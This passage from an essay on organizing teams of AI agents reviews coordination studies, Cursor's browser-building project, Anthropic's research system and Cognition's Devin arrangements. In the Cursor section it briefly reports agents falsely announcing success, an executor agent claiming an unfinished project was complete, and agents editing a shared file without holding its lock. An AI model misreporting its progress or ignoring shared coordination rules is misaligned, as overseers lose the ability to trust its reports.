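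Pushkin and Abbé dealt with this by dividing the work less finely where it was difficult. When the votes on a move disagreed, the model worked out eight moves at a time, starting from the current position and from the one before it, and the program took its votes from these overlapping sequences. Looking ahead sometimes exposed a bad move by showing the trouble it led to. With this method and no manager, o4-mini could solve puzzles with 13 pieces on each side.

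A newer model, GPT-5.2, could handle longer puzzles but struggled with some steps in 15-piece puzzles. Different models tended to struggle with different moves, so voting among different models might work better than voting among copies of one model.

### Two programmers who can't see each other's code

In both puzzles, one worker finished before the next began. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested work that two agents do at the same time. Each agent had to add a different feature to the same program. The features were compatible, but they often required changes to the same or related code. The agents could message each other at any time, but each worked on a separate copy. At the end, software merged the two versions and tested both features.

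Across 652 tasks that each required two features, pairs of agents using GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half as often as one agent that built both features. In a smaller test of 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four.

Messages helped the agents avoid conflicting edits, which occurred in 29.4% of runs when an agent sent a plan in its first message, compared with 51.5% otherwise. But being able to talk made no significant difference to whether the finished features worked. In one case, two agents carefully agreed which lines each would edit but never discussed what values their code should use.

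The researchers examined the causes of 50 failures. In 42% of them, one agent had clearly announced what it was doing and the other carried on as though that work didn't exist. In another 32%, an agent didn't do what it had promised, and the remaining 26% came from poor communication, such as unanswered questions. In the first group, agents failed to predict each other, the problem that Puranam and colleagues call epistemic interdependence. The agents in each pair were copies of the same model, but that wasn't enough to make them predictable to each other.

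These results support giving coupled features to one agent rather than splitting them between two agents who can coordinate only by talking. No pair had a manager or a shared copy of the code, so the results don't show that the pairs needed a manager. Ju's simulations had an orchestrator but no way for equal agents to talk to each other.

All the models in this test date from 2025. Newer ones would probably get more of the features right, but that alone might not close the gap between one agent and two. The weaker models tested had smaller gaps, mostly because they did badly even when working alone.

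### Making somebody accountable

If a team does need someone in charge, giving an agent the title isn't enough. Chen, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Toward an Organizational Science of Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, separated a team's organization (its roles and who is accountable) from its protocol (the procedure that turns the members' work into one answer). They varied whether the chair, the critic or nobody was accountable, and kept everything else the same.

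When the agents voted or debated, it made no real difference which one was labeled accountable, because neither procedure used the label. The label mattered in a protocol where the accountable agent wrote the final answer. Moving it from the chair to the critic raised scores on a set of research questions from 0.34 to 0.42, and scores were higher with the critic accountable in all three repeats. But the chair and the critic ran on different models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4, so the label worked by changing which model wrote the answer. The model that scored higher by itself wasn't reliably the better writer.

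Each result came from only ten questions, repeated three times, so the effect sizes are rough. No protocol clearly beat the best single model. The finding still makes sense, because an agent that is called a manager but has no authority is in the same position as the other team members.

In *OrgAgent*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave the titles real functions. In their artificial company, three executives plan the work, a drafter and a reviewer produce an answer with a specialist's help if necessary, and two more officers finalize the answer and check its format. The researchers compared this company with a flat team of the same agents and with one agent working alone.

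| GPT-5 mini's score | One agent | Flat team | Company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that combine several facts | 51.3 | 50.3 | 69.0 |
| Reasoning about long stories | 29.0 | 62.5 | 64.8 |
| Reading comprehension | 31.3 | 28.8 | 63.4 |

The company also scored highest on the first and third tests with the other two models, GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 3.1 8B, but on the long stories both models did better in the flat team. The company used 46% to 79% fewer tokens than the flat team, so its advantage over that team didn't come from extra computing. Its advantage over the single agent might have come from extra computing, because with GPT-5 mini it used four to seven times as many tokens. Scores on the first and third tests also depend on how closely an answer's wording matches a reference answer, so a final officer that trims answers to the expected form could raise them without better reasoning.

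### Thompson's types as managers

A fire crew has to divide its work, because one helicopter can't be in two places. Ji, Hyun and Chen (2026), in *Organizational principles enable collective intelligence in embodied AI*, used 25 simulated wildfire missions with up to 50 firefighters, bulldozers, drones and helicopters, each controlled by a language model. They based two kinds of manager on Thompson's types of interdependence. A horizontal manager handles pooled work, for example by sending drones to search different areas. A vertical manager handles sequential work by dividing a mission into phases and starting each phase when the previous one is complete.

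The largest mission had one vertical manager above five horizontal ones. Its teams first looked for the fire, water and civilians, then monitored the fire and found safe routes. Next they filled the helicopters and moved crews into position, and finally they cut firebreaks and put out the flames.

Teams with hierarchies designed by a human expert succeeded in 53.1% of runs. Teams organized by four earlier methods, some of which also used leaders or a central planner, succeeded in between 6.9% and 13.5%. The advantage held across eight models, including ChatGPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Larger models didn't always make better teams, and the much smaller Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6 did best.

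Ji and colleagues adopted Thompson's types of interdependence, but they used a manager where he would have relied on rules or a plan. They didn't test a team with a fixed schedule and standing search areas, so the managers may have helped mainly by supplying a plan. But some missions included a broken helicopter or a second fire, which a fixed schedule couldn't have allowed for. The researchers left reciprocal work for later studies.

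The design of the hierarchy also mattered. Teams succeeded in 42.2% of runs when one language model designed the hierarchy and a second criticized the design, but in only 35.2% without the critic. The uncriticized designs had more managers and more layers, and their teams were more than three times as likely as teams in human-designed hierarchies to fail because of badly assigned work.

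## What large projects run by AI agents show

Companies that sell AI agents have tried much bigger projects than most controlled experiments allow, with hundreds of agents working for days on one product. They usually ran each project once and changed several things between attempts, so their reports are better evidence of how an arrangement fails than of which one works best.

### Twenty agents and one file

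Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools, wanted its agents to build a web browser from scratch. Wilson Lin recalls in *Towards self-driving codebases* that the first attempt used a single agent, which lost track of the job and kept announcing success long before it had finished. Lin then had the agent map the dependencies between parts of the browser, and he manually started separate agents on those parts. More work got done, but the results weren't much better, because the agents couldn't talk to each other or comment on the project as a whole.

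Next, Cursor gave the agents equal status and a shared file. Each agent read the file to see what the others were doing, claimed a task and recorded its progress. A lock let only one agent use the file at a time, so two agents couldn't claim the same task. Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three and spent most of their time waiting. Some held the lock too long or never released it, and others changed the file without holding it.

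Even agents that used the lock correctly would have had this problem. Suppose a task takes 12 minutes, and the agent holds the file's lock for four of them. One agent working alone finishes five tasks an hour. But only 15 four-minute turns with the lock fit into an hour, so any number of agents together can finish at most 15 tasks an hour, the output of three agents. The agents had no manager, but the lock creates the same kind of queue as Galbraith's overloaded manager.

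Cursor then dropped the locks. Agents could read the file at any time, and an attempt to change it failed only if the file had changed since they last read it. This was simpler and broke less often, but the agents now chose small, safe changes and avoided the hard parts of the browser. They worked for long periods without making progress. The workers who choose their own tasks in Raveendran and colleagues' model could leave similar gaps.

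In these two failures, nobody was responsible for the hard parts. Cursor could have fixed that by giving each agent one section of the program to own, as the minicomputer manufacturer did with its engineers. Lin doesn't report trying this, so the failures don't show that building a browser requires a manager.

### Planners, workers and a judge

Instead, Cursor separated the roles. Planners studied the code and created tasks, and workers completed them without talking to one another. At the end of each cycle, a judge decided whether to continue. According to Lin's first post, this design solved most of the coordination problems. Hundreds of agents worked on the same code with few conflicts and wrote more than a million lines in about a week.

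The follow-up post describes more of the designs Cursor tried. In an early version, a planner wrote the plan and another agent, the executor, was responsible for carrying it out. All the agents had to wait for the slowest worker, and the plan couldn't change until the next cycle. Cursor then removed the judge and let the executor do the planning as well. The executor began to stop at random, do the workers' jobs itself, create too few tasks and claim that the project was complete. According to Lin, it had too much to do, because it was planning, researching, supervising, reviewing code and merging the results all at once.

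In the final design, a root planner is responsible for the whole browser and writes no code. If its job is too big, it creates subplanners for separate areas, and they can do the same. Each worker gets its own copy of the program, completes one task and sends a report to the planner that asked for it. The report includes the finished work, concerns and unexpected discoveries, so a planner can learn of problems it never asked about. The basic question tree doesn't allow this.

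Cursor had also created an integrator to check quality and merge everyone's changes. Unlike the integrators in Lawrence and Lorsch's plastics firms, who moved between departments, all the work had to pass through Cursor's integrator. At the system's later peak of about 1,000 sets of changes an hour, one integrator would have had 3.6 seconds for each. Cursor removed the role because workers could resolve conflicts between their changes themselves.

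So the final system splits a manager's functions between planners and workers. The planners divide the work and handle exceptions, while the workers combine the parts with ordinary code-merging software.

Cursor's system also tolerates mistakes. When Cursor required every set of changes to be free of errors, a single typo could halt the project, and agents got in each other's way trying to fix it. Cursor then accepted a small, steady number of errors, and it recommends a final round of repairs before any release. In Galbraith's terms, this is slack, because a lower standard during the work leaves agents with fewer things to settle immediately.

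### Does the browser work?

When Cursor announced the browser, the project's automated checks were failing and it had no build instructions, according to the programmer Simon Willison's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026). Cursor soon added instructions, and Willison got the browser running. Google's home page looked mostly right, apart from badly styled buttons and a huge plus sign. Willison's blog was readable, but the browser repeated a closing quotation mark where it didn't belong.

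Willison found this very impressive, having predicted a browser of roughly this quality for 2029, but didn't expect it to compete with Chrome any time soon. The test shows that the agents' parts fitted together well enough to display real pages, but not whether anybody could maintain the code. Cognition, which makes a coding agent called Devin, tried building products with agents and no code review. In Latent Space's *The Age of Async Agents*, an interview from 2026, Cognition's co-founder Walden Yan says that the code became unmanageable after about two weeks, and that changing the colour of one button could mean finding ten versions of it. Cursor's main run lasted one week, about half as long.

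A browser is also unusually well specified. Public standards describe in detail how it should treat a web page, and Cursor put copies of some of them in the project for the agents to consult. Willison had earlier called the existing test suites for browsers "the cheat code" for a project like this. Two agents working on different parts of the browser can often look up what the other's part must do, while the freelancers building the ambulance app had no comparable standards or tests.

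Cursor had problems when it had to supply the specification itself. A vague instruction to implement the standards led agents to work in depth on obscure features, and the first version had a structure that couldn't grow into a full browser. In a later run, agents reorganized the program into many self-contained parts. The code was badly broken at first but worked again within days, and the agents then did several times as much work because they spent less time waiting for the program to compile. The modular design, rather than the planners, may therefore explain some of the success.

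Cursor also moved from Claude Opus 4.5 to OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and then GPT-5.2, and kept rewriting the agents' prompts. Lin thinks the wording of the prompts mattered more than the models or the software that organized them. If that's right, the equal agents might have done much better with the later prompts, but Lin doesn't report testing this.

It is also unclear how much a team added. In the same Latent Space interview, Cognition describes having a single Devin work for a long time on rebuilding a Windows-style operating system, which it apparently managed. Cognition never published that demonstration, so it is weak evidence, but it suggests that one agent can go much further than Cursor's first attempt did.

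### Many readers, one report

In June 2025, Anthropic reported a large gain from dividing work. In its research system, a lead agent splits a question among subagents, which search separately and send back condensed findings. Anthropic's *How We Built Our Multi-Agent Research System* describes the system as especially good at questions with several independent directions. On an internal test, a team led by Claude Opus 4, with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents, did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone, an improvement that would raise a score of 40 to 76.

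The team also used far more computing. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) puts its use at 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat and 3.75 times as many as a single agent. According to a summary by the software company ZenML, the number of tokens explained 80% of the variation in performance, so the team may have done better mainly because it read more.

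Dat Tran and Douwe Kiela of Stanford tested that possibility in April 2026. In *When one agent beats your multi-agent system*, they report that a single agent matched or beat a team with the same total computing budget. Kim and colleagues, who also tried to equalize budgets, found only a small gain for teams of peers in web research.

However, comparisons at equal budgets show only whether a team makes better use of the same amount of computing. A customer may instead want to know how to get better results by using four times as much. Epoch AI argues that a single agent can't do this well, because models become less reliable as the text they are working with grows. A team can divide the reading among several agents, so each works with a shorter text. On this view, Anthropic's subagents are useful even if they use computing inefficiently.

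### What reading and writing have in common, and what they don't

Yan published "Don't Build Multi-Agents" the day before Anthropic's post appeared. Floyd, in *Your Multi-Agent System Is an Org Chart*, quotes its claim that agents working together in 2025 produced only "fragile systems", and adds that Cognition included the year deliberately because it expected the situation to change.

Yan's example is a copy of the mobile game Flappy Bird, with one agent making the background and another making the bird. In *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems*, an account of a later session with Yan, both agents do what the lead agent asked, but the first produces scenery that looks like Super Mario and the second produces a bird from some other game.

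Yan recommends giving both agents everything the lead agent knows, but doesn't think that is enough. Every action involves unstated decisions, such as a drawing style, a way of naming things or what to do in a rare case. If two agents act at the same time, neither can see what the other has just decided. Yan considers it safer to have one agent finish before the next begins, and to give the next agent a full record of the earlier work. That record eventually gets too long, so Cognition trained a separate model to pick out what the next agent needs.

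Anthropic's system mostly avoids this problem because its subagents read rather than write. Suppose ten people research the lighthouse for the guidebook. One person's search through harbour records doesn't change what another will find in old newspapers. If they come back with different construction dates, the editor can compare them. But if two people write the harbour walk, one may call the path easy while the other sends wheelchair users a different way. Each has made a decision that affects the other's text, perhaps without realising it.

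In Malone and Crowston's terms, reading creates a flow of findings to whoever combines them, while writing also requires the parts to fit together. In Thompson's terms, interdependence is mostly pooled in reading and often reciprocal in writing. According to Plushcap's summary of a post by the software company LangChain, LangChain compared the two companies' advice and similarly concluded that reading is easier to do in parallel than writing.

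Whether a task involves reading or writing is only a rough guide to how well it can be divided. Finding the hidden character in Xu and colleagues' script test involved only reading, but splitting it worked badly because the clues made sense only together. Some writing can be divided easily, as when sixty people write restaurant listings at once.

### One writer and several advisers

In April 2026, Cognition said that a narrower class of multi-agent systems now worked, in which extra agents contribute ideas but only one writes (Cognition, 2026). ZenML's *Multi-Agent Systems in Production* (2026) describes the arrangements Cognition was using.

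In the first, one Devin writes code and another reviews it. The reviewer finds an average of two bugs in each proposed set of changes, and about 58% of them are severe. Cognition doesn't show the reviewer the writer's instructions or reasoning. The reviewer works back from the code, so it can question a bad instruction that the writer followed. It also has much less text to read than a writer that has been working for hours. The writer then decides which criticisms to act on, because it has the user's request.

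This doesn't necessarily contradict Yan's advice to share everything, because the reviewer isn't making a part that has to fit with the others. Missing context does less damage when somebody who has the context makes the final decision.

In a second arrangement, a small, cheap model does the work and can consult a stronger one. This is close to Garicano's hierarchy, except that his workers know when they are stuck. Cognition's first small model was often bad at judging when to ask for help or what to ask about. The arrangement worked better with two strong models, each handling the kinds of problems it was better at, but this saved much less money.

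The third arrangement has a manager. Cognition's announcement *Devin can now Manage Devins* (March 2026) describes a main Devin that divides a project, assigns the pieces to other Devins on separate machines, resolves conflicts and compiles the results. "Only one writes" makes more sense here as one writer for each piece, since the other Devins also write code and the project has several writers. The announcement suggests jobs that are easy to separate, such as testing an application page by page, checking each service for security problems, and replacing one set of icons with another according to a shared instruction.

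Cognition also let Devins message one another freely, but found the result chaotic. It considers swarms of agents that negotiate among themselves mostly a distraction. It bases this judgment on experience, not a controlled comparison, and by April it was already selling the managed version. Its figures for the reviewer are also inconclusive, because they include the bugs found but not the bugs missed, or how many the original writer would have caught on a second look.

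### Nine hundred and fifty agents looking at DNA

In a much larger search in 2026, Claude agents found an unusual system in the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria, according to Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), published on September 23. CRISPR, the basis of modern gene editing, was also first noticed as an odd repeated pattern in DNA. About 950 agents took part, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026), and the search lasted 21 hours, according to Hunt's *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026). If all the agents worked throughout, a single agent would have needed more than two years to do the same work.

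Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues explain in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that they wanted agents to examine DNA sequences because ordinary software sorts them by features chosen in advance, so it misses oddities nobody thought to list. A human expert might spot these but can't read billions of sequences. The agents surveyed reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, in a collection of 1.9 billion groups of related proteins. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic says Claude discovered novel enzyme system* (2026) reports that the agents identified 3,500 candidate systems and narrowed them to 20.

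Most of this work is pooled, because whether one stretch of DNA contains a strange repeat doesn't depend on what another agent finds elsewhere. But a candidate's place on the final shortlist of 20 depends on the other 3,499 candidates, so somebody or something has to compare them.

Anthropic wrote that its scientists gave "only high-level direction". Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, disputes how independent the search was. The Copenhagen team had studied the same enzymes for four years and had shared unpublished work with Claude. Mestre called Anthropic's result "essentially the same finding". He didn't allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the agents more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic replied that it doesn't train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team can't see them, according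 to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

People did some of the dividing, since Yoon and colleagues write that they chose reverse transcriptases as the test case. The dispute is about what happened after that. Yoon and colleagues say transcripts show Claude noticing the repeats by looking directly at the DNA, which supports Anthropic's account, although they all work for Anthropic. But the company's announcement says that in its approach agents and humans collaborate "in every step of the process", which is hard to reconcile with people giving only high-level direction.

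If scientists steered the agents towards this family of enzymes, the search is weaker evidence that agents can recognize something nobody expected. It would still show that hundreds of agents can share a search of this kind, because that depends on how separate the DNA sequences are, not on who picked them.

### Training agents to organize themselves

In August 2025 the research organization Epoch AI argued that designers would soon stop specifying so much of this structure. Anthropic's research system had fixed roles, such as an agent for citations, and its prompt stated how many subagents to start for different kinds of question. Epoch AI compared such instructions to "let's think step by step", a phrase users once added to prompts to get better reasoning. Training made that phrase unnecessary, and Epoch AI expected training to do the same for fixed roles. An agent trained to work with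 others could decide for itself how many helpers it needs, how to split the task and what to do when the helpers conflict.

Cursor's experience gives this some support. Its planners created only a few tasks when told to create "many", and far more when told to create 20 to 100. A planner with suitable training might not need the numbers. Lin goes further, suggesting that the models came to work like a software team on their own, since nobody trained them to, and that this may therefore be the right way to organize such projects. But Cursor's staff chose the roles, and kept changing them until the system worked.

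Some systems have since been trained to coordinate agents. In early 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 with a "self-directed agent swarm", a phrase quoted by Willison. Doubleword's *The swarm that designs itself* describes a design that still has an orchestrator, which gives workers limited tasks and receives only their conclusions. According to R&D World, Anthropic's Claude Science, a research tool released later that year, also has a coordinating agent that starts specialists as it needs them, along with a reviewer. These systems have fewer fixed roles but still use a manager.

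Epoch AI expected big gains on tasks that split into parts needing little shared context. It thought most economically important tasks were like that, but acknowledged that the proportion was an open question. On other tasks, an agent working on one part needs a way to tell the others about a discovery that should change their work. Cognition's April post identifies this problem, which choosing the right number of helpers won't solve.
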